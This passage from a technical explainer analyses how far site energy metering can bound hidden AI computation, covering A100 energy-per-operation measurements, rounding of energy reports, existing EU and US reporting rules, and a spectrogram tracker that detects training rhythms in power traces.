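With less declared work, there is less spare energy. At 20% of capacity, the energy limit is 0.69. With more declared work, the chip has less free time, and at 60% the capacity limit is 0.80. The worst case is always where the two limits cross, provided that uncertainty about overhead doesn't exceed the capacity limit on its own. If *s* stands for (*r*<sub>high</sub> − *r*<sub>low</sub>) ÷ *r*<sub>hidden</sub> and *b* for Δ*P*<sub>0</sub> ÷ (*r*<sub>hidden</sub> × *F*<sub>max</sub>), setting the limits equal gives

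*h* = (*γ* − *b*) ÷ (*s* + *γ*) and β = *γ* × (*s* + *b*) ÷ (*s* + *γ*)

For the A100, *s* is about 2.14 and *b* about 0.26, which again gives 0.42 and 1.16.

This is a cautious upper bound. It assumes that the declared work, the overhead and the hidden work can all use the least possible energy at the same time, and Kimpson and colleagues don't show that any real schedule can achieve this. It also uses Nvidia's published peak speeds. With the speeds that the researchers' own programs reached, the bound would be 0.91.

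In a demonstration on an A100, the energy test accepted hidden work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity in the declared number format. The true worst case for a verifier with a meter and a confirmed number format is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16. Even 0.41 is too high for a verifier who wants to account for nearly all of a site's computing.

### How the measurements worked

Most of the measurements came from a single A100, which multiplied 2,048 by 2,048 matrices back to back for about 1.5 seconds at a time. Each multiplication takes 2 × 2,048<sup>3</sup> operations, or about 17 billion. Kimpson and colleagues divided the energy used by the number of operations.

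They tested all 60 combinations of five number formats, two data locations and six kinds of operand, from all zeros to patterns that switch every bit between one number and the next. They measured each factor's effect by varying it while keeping the other two fixed. Number format changed the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5, operand values by a factor of 1.88, and data location by only 4%. Matrix multiplication reuses its data heavily, so location would probably matter more in work that uses each number only a few times.

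Across all the combinations, the energy per operation ranged from 0.786 pJ for int8 zeros to 19.5 pJ for fp32 numbers with bit patterns that take a lot of energy. The calculation of β uses the much narrower range for fp16, 1.10 to 2.19 pJ, because it assumes the verifier has already confirmed the format of the declared work.

Other experiments support the finding about operand values. Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, found that an A100's power varied by up to 67% when they changed only the numbers in the matrices. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes later tests in which the choice of data changed power by almost 40%. In the main tests, which used an A100, the running time stayed the same to within microseconds, so a verifier could not have detected the change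 in energy per operation by timing the job.

To find the range of overhead, Kimpson and colleagues took 25 readings of the chip's power with no work running. The lowest was 62.9 watts, before any program had started, and the highest was 96.2 watts, just after a period of heavy work. Allowing for a 5% meter error at either end widened the range to 59.8–101.0 watts, a span of 41.2 watts.

An idle chip draws power anyway, so a hidden operation adds only the energy above the idle level. To measure this, the researchers ran a fixed amount of fp16 work in a ten-second window, added increasing amounts of extra work, and measured how steeply the total energy rose. Each extra int8 operation added 0.53 pJ and each extra fp16 operation added 0.77 pJ. The bound uses the lower ends of the statistical ranges, 0.51 and 0.76 pJ. Dividing total energy by total operations would have given figures 0.26 to 0.39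 pJ higher and made the meter look more effective than it is. *TokenJoule* (2026), which models the energy use of language models, uses a similar figure of 0.70 pJ for fp16 matrix operations on an A100.

These results leave out the effect of voltage because the computing cluster didn't let the researchers set the chip's clock speed. They estimate that voltage could change the energy per operation about 1.5-fold, based on typical variation of 10% either side of one volt. Liu and colleagues found that voltage on the B200 climbs steeply near the top clock speed, so clock speed could considerably affect the energy per operation. An operator who can choose the clock speed may therefore have more room for hidden work than 1.16 implies.

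The energy readings came from a counter on the chip rather than from a separate meter. Yang and Adámek (2023) found in *Part-time Power Measurements* that the built-in power sensors on the A100 and its successor, the H100, sample power only a quarter of the time. Nvidia doesn't document whether the energy counter has the same gaps. Gaps would matter less here than with a changing workload, because the chip repeated the same calculation throughout each measurement.

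### What can bring the bound down

A verifier usually has more information than the energy total. Kimpson and colleagues recalculated the worst case as they added checks and assumptions, each building on the ones before.

As an illustration, the last column of the table gives the time a site with 100,000 A100s would need to perform 10<sup>26</sup> hidden operations, the reporting threshold in the former US executive order. The calculation assumes that the single-chip bound applies to every chip and that the operator always has the most favourable amount of declared work.

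| What the verifier knows or assumes | β | Days to reach 10<sup>26</sup> hidden operations |
|---|---|---|
| The declared work ran in the declared number format | 1.16 | 32 |
| Also, the energy per declared operation, from re-running the work at a known clock speed | 0.34 | 109 |
| Also, hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as two tested parts of a language model | 0.071 | 520 |
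| Also, the chip was loaded and busy throughout, so the overhead range is narrower | 0.059 | 630 |

Replacing the 1.10–2.19 pJ range with a measurement lowers the bound to 0.34. The verifier re-runs declared work on its own computers, using the same data, and measures the energy. The operator can then no longer overstate how much energy the data required per operation. But the verifier's chips may differ from the operator's, so Kimpson and colleagues allow an error of 0.05 pJ per operation. Their measurements on three more A100s agreed to within 2–3%. Differences between chip models or manufacturers could be larger, and an error of 0.2 pJ would raise the bound to about 0.54.

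The operator's software could also differ from the version the verifier re-runs. Liu and colleagues wrote a matrix multiplication program for the B200 that used 5.6% less energy than the best version in Nvidia's own library. An operator that made a similar improvement on the A100 but gave the verifier the older program would save 0.06 to 0.12 pJ on each fp16 operation, which is more than the 0.05 pJ allowance.

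An even bigger obstacle is that the verifier may not know the clock speed. The operator can then run the declared work at a more energy-efficient speed than the re-run uses, and the bound stays near 1. Kimpson and colleagues note that no method for confirming the speed is ready to deploy. They suggest that an antenna beside the rack might detect it, because a circuit emits radio waves at its switching frequency. Until such a method works, re-running reduces the bound very little, though it is still useful for checking that the declared work was genuine.

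The next reduction, to 0.071, depends on what the hidden work is. The figure of 0.51 pJ comes from multiplying zeros, which produces nothing useful. The researchers also took one layer of a trained language model, Pythia-6.9B, converted it to int8 and ran it on real text in two configurations. Each extra operation added 2.54 pJ in one and 3.21 pJ in the other. Using the lower figure, with a small statistical allowance, the spare energy can support only about a fifth as much hidden work. However, tests of one layer in two configurations can't establish that all useful work uses this much energy, and neither test involved training. A verifier who relied on 0.071 would need to show that other kinds of hidden work couldn't use less energy per operation.

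The final reduction comes from excluding the lowest overhead reading, which was taken on a chip that had not yet started a program. A chip doing both declared and hidden work can't be in that state. Excluding the reading narrows the overhead range from 41.2 to 31.3 watts. Overhead still accounts for about 70% of the bound. If a trusted sensor at the site could measure overhead directly, the bound would fall to 0.030.

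Alternatively, the verifier could assume that the hidden work uses fp16. Kimpson and colleagues consider this reasonable if the concern is someone secretly training a leading model, because they don't think int8 is practical for such training. Under this assumption, the chip performs hidden operations no faster than declared ones, and each uses more energy, so the bound falls from 1.16 to 0.66. The assumption is less suitable for a rule against secret inference, since trained models can run in int8.

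With current methods, an energy total can't rule out a hidden training run about as large as the declared one. The smaller bounds would make the total much more useful, but they depend on measuring clock speed and knowing what kind of work an operator might hide.

### A matching total does not prove the claim

All of these bounds assume that the declared work ran, which a meter can't confirm. If it did run, the operator can use only the difference between the work's highest and lowest plausible energy for hidden work. If it didn't, nearly all the energy that the verifier expected it to use is available. With a large enough false declaration, the only limit is the chip's capacity. This is why compute accounting checks the declared work before subtracting it from the total.

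The A100 measurements also indicate how low an energy total must be to disprove a claim. Suppose a declared run consisted of 10<sup>25</sup> fp16 operations on A100s, all in matrix multiplications like those in the tests. At 1.10 to 2.19 pJ per operation, the chips would have used between about 3,060 and 6,080 MWh. A total of 2,000 MWh for the chips would be too low for that run. A total of 4,000 MWh would be consistent with the claim, but also with a smaller run that used more energy per operation.

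### Better estimates when the operator cooperates

Two experiments on small machines show how much an estimate can improve when the verifier knows roughly what kind of work to expect. A researcher tried to estimate the number of operations in simulated training runs from power readings, without access to the code. The runs performed ordinary training steps on random data, and the true count came from the shapes of the matrices.

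One machine was a Jetson Orin Nano, a small single-board computer with an Nvidia graphics chip. The researcher used 21 training configurations, fitted an estimator to 14 and tested it on the other seven, then repeated this with 200 random splits. The average error was 4.5%, but in 59% of the splits at least one estimate was wrong by more than 10%.

The other was a computer with two Nvidia V100s, older data centre chips, on which the researcher tested 88 configurations. A simple formula using only power had a median error of 12.9%. Adding data on memory activity and on traffic between the chips raised the error to 15.1%. A small neural network that combined power, running time and the other signals did best, with a median error of 10.4%.

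These results are consistent with the much larger bound for the A100. The researcher used one number format on each machine, fp32 on the Jetson and fp16 on the V100s, which removed the largest source of variation. The configurations also kept the chips busy at least 80% of the time, and the researcher fitted the estimators to known runs on the same machines. Under these conditions, operations and energy rise together.

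The researcher then altered some of the V100 runs to mislead the estimators. The strongest disguise raised the median error to about 25%, and in the worst case the estimate was 41% too low. With that error, a run of 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations would appear to fall below a limit of 10<sup>26</sup>. A determined operator might mislead the estimators more, because the same researcher devised both the disguises and the estimators, and excluded any disguise that more than doubled the chip-hours.

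A method like this could help check a cooperative company's estimates, where the main concern is a mistake in the arithmetic. The method here relied on sensors on the machines. For an international agreement, the verifier would need a separate meter and would have to expect deliberate deception, so the A100 study is a better guide.

### From one chip to a whole site

β would vary with the type of chip, partly because the relative speeds of number formats differ. According to *FP8 is All You Need (Part 2)* (2026), the B200 can perform 4,500 trillion int8 operations a second, twice its fp16 rate, which is the same ratio as on the A100. In one version of the newer B300, the int8 rate is only 150 trillion, about a fifteenth of the fp16 rate. Hiding work in int8 would make little sense on that chip, but its 8-bit floating-point format is still twice as fast as fp16. A verifier would have to measure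 the energy that each format uses.

Calculating a chip's peak speed requires the right clock rate. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) reports that the H100's matrix circuits run at up to 1,830 MHz in the shorter number formats, while the surrounding circuits can reach 1,980 MHz. Using the higher rate would overstate the chip's capacity in those formats by about 8%.

Chips of the same model also differ from one another. *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (2022) reports tests of more than 90% of the graphics chips in five large computing centres. Within each centre, the performance of nominally identical chips varied by 8% on average and by as much as 22%. These figures measure speed rather than energy, so they aren't directly comparable with the 2–3% agreement between A100s, but they suggest that a few test chips may not represent a whole site.

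The site's other equipment adds more uncertainty. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated how power is divided in data centres using Nvidia's GB200 systems at peak load. For every watt used by the AI chips, other parts of the servers use 0.53 watts. Network switches, other computing equipment, cooling and electrical losses bring the site's total to 2.44 watts. The AI chips therefore account for about 41% of the power at the site meter.

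A 100 MW site with these proportions would use 41 MW for its AI chips and 59 MW for everything else. If the verifier could predict the 59 MW only to within 5% either way, the range of uncertainty would be 5.9 MW, or 14% of the chips' power. Metering the servers instead of the whole site would reduce the non-chip power the verifier has to estimate from 1.44 to 0.53 watts per watt of chip power. That requires more meters, but it would avoid the uncertainty about cooling, which can be large. Epoch AI notes that the efficiency of air-cooled and water-cooled chillers can differ by a factor of two.

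Assuming a fixed ratio between chip power and total power may also give poor estimates. *Fine-Grained Energy Prediction For Parallellized LLM Inference With PIE-P* (2025) tested whether the energy reported by chips could predict the total energy of the machines that contained them. During inference, the average error ranged from 28.5% to 44.2%, depending on the language model. A verifier estimating chip energy from the total would face the same variation in the ratio.

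Kimpson and colleagues don't give a formula for a whole site. If every chip were identical and the verifier could account for the other equipment, multiplying the single-chip bound by the number of chips would be a reasonable starting point. Most of the difficulty comes from mixed sites, where the operator chooses which chips do the declared work. For example, the operator could run that work on its most efficient chips, claim to have used older ones that need more energy, and use the saved energy for hidden work.

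Baker and colleagues describe a related problem. For example, the power readings from two servers might each be consistent with either of two jobs, A or B. The first server could have done 100 units of A or 200 of B, and the second 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator declares 100 units of A on the first server and 100 of B on the second, but the first actually did 200 units of B and the second did 200 of A. The operator can produce all the declared results and has secretly done an equal amount of extra work. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier accept only combinations of jobs that come close to the most work the servers could have done. The verifier would reject this declaration because swapping the two jobs would have doubled the output.

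## What rounding costs the verifier

The limits in the previous section assume that the verifier knows exactly how much energy the site used. Kimpson and colleagues justify this assumption for ordinary meter noise, which is as likely to be high as low and so averages out over a long measurement. Rounding errors may not average out, because an operator who knows the bin edges can choose where its power falls within each bin and so make the errors all too high or all too low.

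### The energy that fits inside a bin

Suppose a site's declared work needs 90 MW and the operator reports power in 5 MW bins. The report reads "90–95" whether the site draws 90 MW or 94.9 MW, so the operator can add nearly 5 MW of hidden work without changing it. The verifier could assume that every reading lies at the top of its bin, but it would then accuse honest operators of using energy they never drew. To avoid these false alarms, it has to treat the whole bin as unexplained:

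unexplained computation = bin width × duration × operations per joule

With the bin width in watts and the duration in seconds, the first two terms give an energy in joules, which the third converts into operations. The result is the uncertainty that rounding adds to what β, the hidden-compute bound, already measures.

Suppose a 100 MW site reports in 5 MW bins for 90 days, or 2,160 hours. The bin leaves 5 × 2,160 = 10,800 MWh unexplained, which is 3.9 × 10<sup>13</sup> joules. If each chip, with its share of the cooling and other equipment, draws 1.4 kW and performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, each joule supports about 2.9 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations. The unexplained energy could then power 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, keeping about 3,600 chips busy for the whole period. Running at 100 MW with these chips, the whole site would perform 20 times as many operations.

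Those chip figures are assumptions, and the result depends heavily on them. The table compares them with two sets of values based on the measurements in earlier sections.

| Hidden work | Operations per joule | Unexplained operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed chip: 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second at 1.4 kW | 2.9 × 10<sup>11</sup> | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| B200 at half its peak fp16 speed, 2.44 kW | 4.6 × 10<sup>11</sup> | 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
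| Extra fp16 work on A100s that are already running, 0.76 pJ per operation | 1.3 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 5.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

The B200 row uses an fp16 peak of 2,250 trillion operations a second, 50% utilisation and an assumed 1 kW per chip. It also uses Epoch AI's ratio of 2.44 watts at the site meter for every watt the chips use.

The A100 is an older chip, but it gives the highest figure because that row counts only the extra energy each hidden operation uses. The declared work already accounts for the idle power, the servers and the network switches. The figure is an upper limit because the hidden work would also need at least some extra cooling.

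How much these amounts matter depends on the rule. The US threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations is no longer in force. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties for the developer. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. With 5 MW bins, an operator could hide 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 81 days on the assumed chips or 50 days on B200s. Hiding 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take about 810 or 500 days.

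At a site using B200s, a verifier would need bins of about 0.28 MW to keep rounding from hiding more than a tenth of the EU threshold in 90 days. Even bins that small might not be enough for an operator with many sites, because the threshold applies to all the computing that went into a model, wherever it took place.

### Rounding every hour or rounding the total

Now suppose the operator reports each hour's energy use in 5 MWh bins, and the verifier adds up the 2,160 hourly figures. An hour at 5 MW uses 5 MWh, so these bins are as coarse as the ones above.

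In the worst case, the operator arranges the declared work so that its hourly energy use falls at the bottom of a bin, fills the rest of the bin with hidden work, and pauses the hidden work before the hour's total reaches the next bin. The operator can hide up to 5 MWh per hour this way, or up to 10,800 MWh over 2,160 hours.

The error is far smaller if the operator can't steer and the hourly figures fall at random places within their bins. The verifier's best estimate for each hour is then the middle of the bin. The error is equally likely to take any value between −2.5 and +2.5 MWh, and for a bin of width *w* the average squared error is *w*<sup>2</sup> ÷ 12. Taking the square root gives a typical error of *w* ÷ √12, or 1.44 MWh. Independent errors partly cancel, so the typical error in a sum grows only with the square root of the number of hours:

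√2,160 × 1.44 MWh ≈ 67 MWh

On the assumed chips, 67 MWh is enough for about 7 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, less than a hundredth of the EU threshold.

An honest training site's rounding errors may not cancel this way, because its load is too steady. The site in the first section's example draws an average of 90.8 MW while its job runs. The middle of its bin is 92.5 MWh, so the verifier overestimates its use by 1.7 MWh every hour. Over 90 days without a stoppage, the error would reach about 3,700 MWh. The random model better fits an inference site whose load moves through several bins each day.

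A verifier can also make the errors random, a technique called dithering. Its sealed meter could add a random amount between 0 and 5 MWh to each reading and then round down to a multiple of 5. An hour of 90.8 MWh would appear as 90 84% of the time and as 95 the other 16%, which averages out to 90.8. The operator can't steer the errors because it doesn't know the random amounts, and the typical error in a 90-day total is at most 116 MWh. The drawback for the operator is that the verifier can average many reports to recover the steady load that the rounding was supposed to hide.

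A simpler solution is to round a running total, like the reading on a household meter that never resets. The table shows a site that uses 94 MWh every hour, with every reported figure rounded down to a multiple of 5 MWh.

| Hour | Energy used in the hour (MWh) | Hourly figure, rounded | Running total | Running total, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94 | 90 | 94 | 90 |
| 2 | 94 | 90 | 188 | 185 |
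| 3 | 94 | 90 | 282 | 280 |
| 4 | 94 | 90 | 376 | 375 |
| 5 | 94 | 90 | 470 | 470 |

The hourly figures add up to 450 MWh, so they miss 20 MWh in five hours. The running total misses 4 MWh after one hour and nothing after five. Energy that rounding leaves out of one report stays in the total and shows up in a later one. If the count starts at zero, the true total is always less than one bin above the reported figure, so the unexplained energy stays below 5 MWh, or about 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, however long the period. If the verifier subtracts one rounded total from another, the difference can be wrong by up to 5 MWh in either direction.

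The operator could therefore use much wider bins for a running total and send it only once, at the end of the 90 days. Rounded in steps of 1,000 MWh, the total would leave room for about 10<sup>24</sup> operations, less than a tenth of what 5 MWh hourly bins can leave. For a claim about the amount of computation, one coarse total gives the verifier a tighter limit than 2,160 finer hourly figures and reveals much less about the site's daily activity.

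### Equal bins, proportional bins and meter error

Equal bins have the same width at every power level, while proportional bins get wider as power rises. If each proportional bin covers a 5% increase, one bin runs from 100 to 105 MW and the next from 105 to 110.25 MW. Covering the range from 1 to 1,000 MW takes 142 of these bins, compared with 200 equal bins of 5 MW.

Equal bins are too coarse for small sites. An equal bin of 5 MW could hide half the power of a 10 MW site, whereas a proportional bin of 5% could hide only about 0.5 MW. At a 1,000 MW site, the equal bin hides at most 5 MW, or 0.5% of the power, but the proportional bin could hide about 50 MW, enough to power 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days on the assumed chips. Proportional bins therefore suit a rule that tolerates a percentage of undeclared computing, but at very large sites they are too coarse to enforce a fixed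 limit such as 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

Equal bins also let an operator hide more power by dividing its computing among many sites. Twenty 5 MW sites, each with its own 5 MW bin, could together hide up to 100 MW. With 5% bins, they could hide about 5 MW, the same as a single 100 MW site. A verifier could use whichever bin is narrower at each site.

There is little point in making the bins much narrower than the meter's own error. Suppose a meter is accurate to within 0.5%. When it reads 100 MW, the true power could be anywhere from about 99.5 to 100.5 MW, a range of 1 MW before any rounding. Rounding widens this range by the width of the bin:

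| Bin width (MW) | Range of possible power (MW) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 6 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.01 | 1.01 |

Reducing the rounding step from 5 MW to 1 MW removes two thirds of the uncertainty, but reducing it from 0.1 MW to 0.01 MW removes only 8%, even though the operator has to report ten times as finely.

Some meter errors also persist over time. Meta's rack readings, for example, were consistently too high. A site drawing a steady 100 MW uses 216,000 MWh in 90 days, and a meter that always reads 0.5% low would miss 1,080 MWh of that. With such a meter, reporting the running total in steps of a few hundred MWh would serve almost as well as steps of 5 MWh.

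Uncertainty about a site's other equipment can matter more than rounding. The 5.9 MW range in the previous section's example is wider than a 5 MW bin, so a verifier in that position would gain more from metering the servers separately than from asking for narrower bins.

### What existing rules already require

Some governments already collect energy figures from AI developers or data centres, but mainly to supervise products, plan electricity grids or compile statistics. The EU's AI Act comes closest to addressing training. Its Annex XI, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires developers of general-purpose models to document each model's training compute, training time and "known or estimated" energy consumption.

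The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025) sets out how companies that sign it will meet their documentation duties. Its template, the *Model Documentation Form*, specifies how precise the figures must be. The EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, can see more detail than the national authorities.

| Item | For the AI Office | For national authorities |
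|---|---|---|
| Energy used for training | MWh, to at least two significant figures | The same |
| Computation used for training | At least two significant figures | Order of magnitude |
| Training time | Days and chip-days, to at least one significant figure | One of four ranges, from under one month to over six |
| Number of parameters | At least two significant figures | One of eight ranges |

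Rounding to two significant figures is only roughly proportional. An entry of 2.0 × 10<sup>4</sup> MWh covers everything from 19,500 to 20,500 MWh, a range of 5%, but the range is about 9% for an entry of 1.1 × 10<sup>4</sup> and about 1% for 9.9 × 10<sup>4</sup>. Chip-day entries can be much coarser. For example, 4 × 10<sup>5</sup> A100-days, rounded to one significant figure, covers a range of 100,000 chip-days, enough for 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations at half the chip's peak fp16 speed.

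The energy figure can also narrow the range left by rounding the computation figure. A national authority might learn only that a run used on the order of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which could be anything from 1 × 10<sup>25</sup> to nearly 10 × 10<sup>25</sup>. But if the form also gives a metered total of 2.0 × 10<sup>4</sup> MWh for the site, the authority can multiply that energy by the operations per joule. The values used earlier for the assumed chip and the B200 give a range of 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. An operator choosing how coarsely to report one quantity therefore has to consider what else the recipient knows.

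Both Annex XI and the form let a developer estimate unknown energy use from the computing resources used. If the developer estimates it this way, comparing the energy and compute entries can't expose a false claim, because one is a multiple of the other. A developer that lacks essential information from its computing or hardware supplier may enter "N/A". Developers are also asked to give the method behind each figure, so the AI Office can at least see whether the energy was measured or estimated.

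Developers send information from the completed form to the authorities only when the AI Office requests specific items. The Office must state its legal basis and purpose, and may ask only for what it needs for its tasks under the Act. Confidentiality rules in Article 78 then protect the answers. The form is useful for supervision, but it doesn't provide for an independent meter or a test of whether the declared training took place.

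A separate EU rule, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), covers data centres rather than models. It applies to those with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment. Each year, their operators report the previous calendar year's total energy use in kilowatt-hours, along with the energy used by the computing equipment. They measure the total where power enters the site and must keep a record of their meters and measurement points for at least ten years.

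Rounding to the nearest kilowatt-hour is insignificant at this scale. A site that averages 90.8 MW uses about 795,000 MWh a year, and a 0.5% meter error would be almost 4,000 MWh. The verifier loses much more detail because the figures are annual totals. The 10,800 MWh of hidden work in the earlier example would be only 1.4% of the year's total, and the operator could easily attribute it to a busier year. The separate figure for computing equipment would help a verifier exclude cooling, but the operator supplies both numbers.

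The regulation's stated purpose is supporting planning and assessing sustainability, including energy efficiency, water use and the reuse of waste heat. The Commission can see data for every site, and each member state can see data for sites on its territory. They must keep the site data confidential and publish only national and EU totals.

The Commission approved a further regulation in September 2026, subject to two months of scrutiny by the European Parliament and the Council. It would add a public label for each site. InfoCom's *Η Κομισιόν ενέκρινε κανονισμό για ετικέτες βιωσιμότητας στα κέντρα δεδομένων* (2026) reports that the labels, due by August 2027, will grade sites on how efficiently they use energy and water but won't disclose their total electricity use. The energy grade depends on the ratio of a site's total energy use to that of its computing equipment. A small site and a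 huge one can have the same ratio, so a verifier can't use the grade to bound a site's computation. Data centres that exclusively serve a member state's defence or civil protection don't have to report to the database.

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) proposed an annual survey of data centers on 27 November 2026. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), the survey would cover sites with at least 1 MW of computing capacity, and the agency expects about 1,400 respondents. The EIA would use the answers to produce national statistics on energy use and electricity demand, and would publish them only in aggregate. The agency's notice doesn't list the questions, so it is unclear how precise the answers would have to be.

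The notice also doesn't specify whether the survey would be mandatory, though *Energy Information Administration announces plans for a mandatory data center survey* (Office of Senator Warren, 2026) quotes an earlier letter in which the EIA planned to make it so. According to the same source, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley had asked the agency for hourly and peak consumption as well as annual figures. Hourly figures would reveal stoppages and daily patterns, but if operators rounded each one separately, the sum could be less reliable than a single annual reading.

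*Information is Power* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), goes further and calls for mandatory reports that divide electricity use between training and inference. This would turn an energy survey into a declaration about workloads, but the verifier would still need a way to check the split.

US utilities may soon provide a partial cross-check. *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) describes a permitting bill that would require utilities to report electricity sales to data centres separately. Congress has since approved the bill (Blum, 2026, *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*). Sales records are harder for the operator to falsify because they come from another company, but they would leave out any electricity that a site generates for itself.

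Texas offers some evidence of how willing operators are to disclose information. The state's grid operator, ERCOT, sent data centre developers a survey of more than 250 questions on topics including energy, water, tax breaks and effects on nearby communities. According to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026), 95% of the projects in the audit responded, on the understanding that individual answers would stay confidential. ERCOT then asked the developers of more than 400 projects for permission to publish their energy and water use, noise levels and locations. By 3 December, only six projects had said they were willing. ERCOT thought this was partly because developers were concerned about revealing exact locations, and offered to publish only the county.

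## How fine in time a report must be to tell training from inference

Energy totals can't show whether a site declared for inference also ran training. The best evidence of training in a power trace is the rhythm of its synchronous iterations, which repeat roughly once a second.

In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, a test for this rhythm needed at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. It then detected at least nine in ten five-minute stretches of undisguised training. With one reading a second, or with readings averaged over a full second, it detected about one in three.

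### A simulated site with and without training

The researchers had no measurements from a large site, so they generated power traces with a model. They took the training part from Ko and Zhu, with cadences from 0.5 to 1.5 Hz. The length of each step varies randomly by about 10%.

They also added a slow drift in the cadence. Random variation between steps leaves the average cadence unchanged, but some slowdowns last long enough to lower it. Hardware problems can cut a run's speed by tens of percent until they clear, and temperature changes over a day can shift it by another 1–2%.

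The main job at the simulated site accounts for 90% of the peak AI power. Four small training runs share another 5%, and four fine-tuning runs, which adapt existing models to particular tasks, share the last 5%. In the comparison case, inference replaces the main job while the eight small jobs continue. The small jobs have weak rhythms of their own, so detecting a rhythm is not enough to tell the two cases apart.

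Ko and Zhu didn't model inference, so Kimpson and colleagues built their own model from descriptions of how serving software works. In their model, generating answers makes power fluctuate irregularly at between 0.1 and 4 Hz. These fluctuations grow and shrink over several seconds, and new prompts add short bursts at random times. They deliberately made inference a difficult comparison by having it fluctuate more than training at the frequencies the test searches, though it has no dominant frequency. They also modelled inference as one serving system. At a real site, the fluctuations of many independent servers would partly cancel, which might make training easier to pick out.

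### Following a rhythm that drifts

The test takes a five-minute trace, with 20 readings a second in the standard set-up, and turns it into a single score:

1. It cuts the trace into 36 overlapping frames. Each frame lasts 16 seconds and starts eight seconds after the one before.
2. It calculates how strongly the power fluctuates at each frequency in each frame. The result is a spectrogram, a grid with time along one side and frequency along the other. A 16-second frame can separate frequencies 1/16 Hz apart, which gives 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz.
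3. It divides each value by the median for its frame and takes the natural logarithm. A frequency at the median scores 0, and one 2.7 times as strong scores about 1. A general rise in the site's power therefore doesn't look like a rhythm.
4. It finds the path through the grid, with one frequency per frame, that has the highest total score. Each 1/16 Hz that the path moves between frames costs one point. The final score is the total divided by 36.

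The program doesn't have to try all of the about 10<sup>49</sup> possible paths. The best path to any point in the grid must extend the best path to some point in the frame before, so the program needs to keep only 23 candidates as it moves from frame to frame. This method, the Viterbi algorithm, had already been used to follow tones in passive sonar and to search for gravitational waves whose frequency slowly changes.

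The path changes frequency only if the gain outweighs the penalty for moving, and this penalty separates training from noise. Without it, the path could jump to the strongest frequency in every frame, and even random fluctuations would score well. A training run leaves a continuous line that the path can follow, even if the line bends. Inference leaves strong points scattered around the grid, and the penalty for moving between them outweighs the gain.

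Every trace has a best path, even one from inference, so the verifier needs a threshold score to tell the two apart. Kimpson and colleagues simulated many traces with inference as the main job and set the threshold at the score that only 1% of them exceeded, about 0.91. A typical inference trace shown in the paper scored 0.73.

Simpler tests look for a peak at one fixed frequency. One of these, a spectral matched filter, divides the trace into pieces of about 51 seconds and averages their spectra. Pieces this long can separate frequencies 0.02 Hz apart, which makes a steady cadence easier to detect because its energy collects in a few narrow frequency bins. But if the cadence wanders by 0.1 Hz, the same energy spreads over many bins and the peak falls towards the background level. The tracker avoids this by examining short frames, in which the cadence changes little, and then joining them.

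| Typical drift in the cadence | Detected by the tracker | Detected by the matched filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% |
| 0.1 Hz | 100% | 59% |
| 0.4 Hz | 100% | 23% |

The tracker detected 96% of training traces even with a drift of 1.5 Hz, far more than an honest run is likely to have. A second fixed-frequency test never detected more than 3%. It works only if the rhythm stays exactly regular for the whole five minutes, and random variation in step length prevents that even without drift.

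Kimpson and colleagues also built a benchmark test that used the average spectrum of each kind of simulated site. It detected every training trace. A real verifier wouldn't have those spectra, but the result shows that five minutes of readings contain enough evidence to detect training and that the tracker's few misses come from its method.

### The slowest meter that works

The researchers then made the meter worse, one setting at a time.

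| Meter | Training traces detected, at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 2 to 20 readings a second, no averaging | Nearly 100% |
| 1 reading a second, no averaging | 33% |
| 1 reading every two seconds, no averaging | No better than chance |
| 20 readings a second, each averaged over 0.5 seconds | 94% |
| 20 readings a second, each averaged over 1 second | 32% |

Slow sampling fails because a meter must take more than two readings per cycle to record a rhythm at its true frequency. With one reading a second, any rhythm faster than 0.5 Hz appears at a false, lower frequency. Cadences of 0.5–0.7 Hz and 1.3–1.5 Hz appear between 0.3 and 0.5 Hz, where the tracker can still find them, but those from 0.7 to 1.3 Hz appear below its search range. The tracker can therefore find only 40% of the assumed range of cadences, which may explain why the detection rate falls to about a third rather than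 to zero.

With two readings a second, this effect is harmless because cadences between 1 and 1.5 Hz appear between 0.5 and 1 Hz, still inside the search range. But some meters have an anti-alias filter, which removes fluctuations that are too fast for the sampling rate. A meter with a sharp filter would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole range. A verifier who chooses the meter could avoid the problem by specifying five or ten readings a second.

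### What averaging removes

The loss from averaging follows from a short calculation. Suppose the site's power rises and falls smoothly around its mean as *A* cos(2π*ft*), where *A* is half the full swing and *f* is the frequency. Averaging over a window of length *τ*, centred on time *t*, gives

(1/*τ*) ∫ *A* cos(2π*fu*) d*u* = *A* × [sin(π*fτ*) ÷ (π*fτ*)] × cos(2π*ft*)

where the integral runs from *t* − *τ*/2 to *t* + *τ*/2. The average still oscillates at the same frequency, but its swing shrinks by the factor

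|sin(π*fτ*) ÷ (π*fτ*)|

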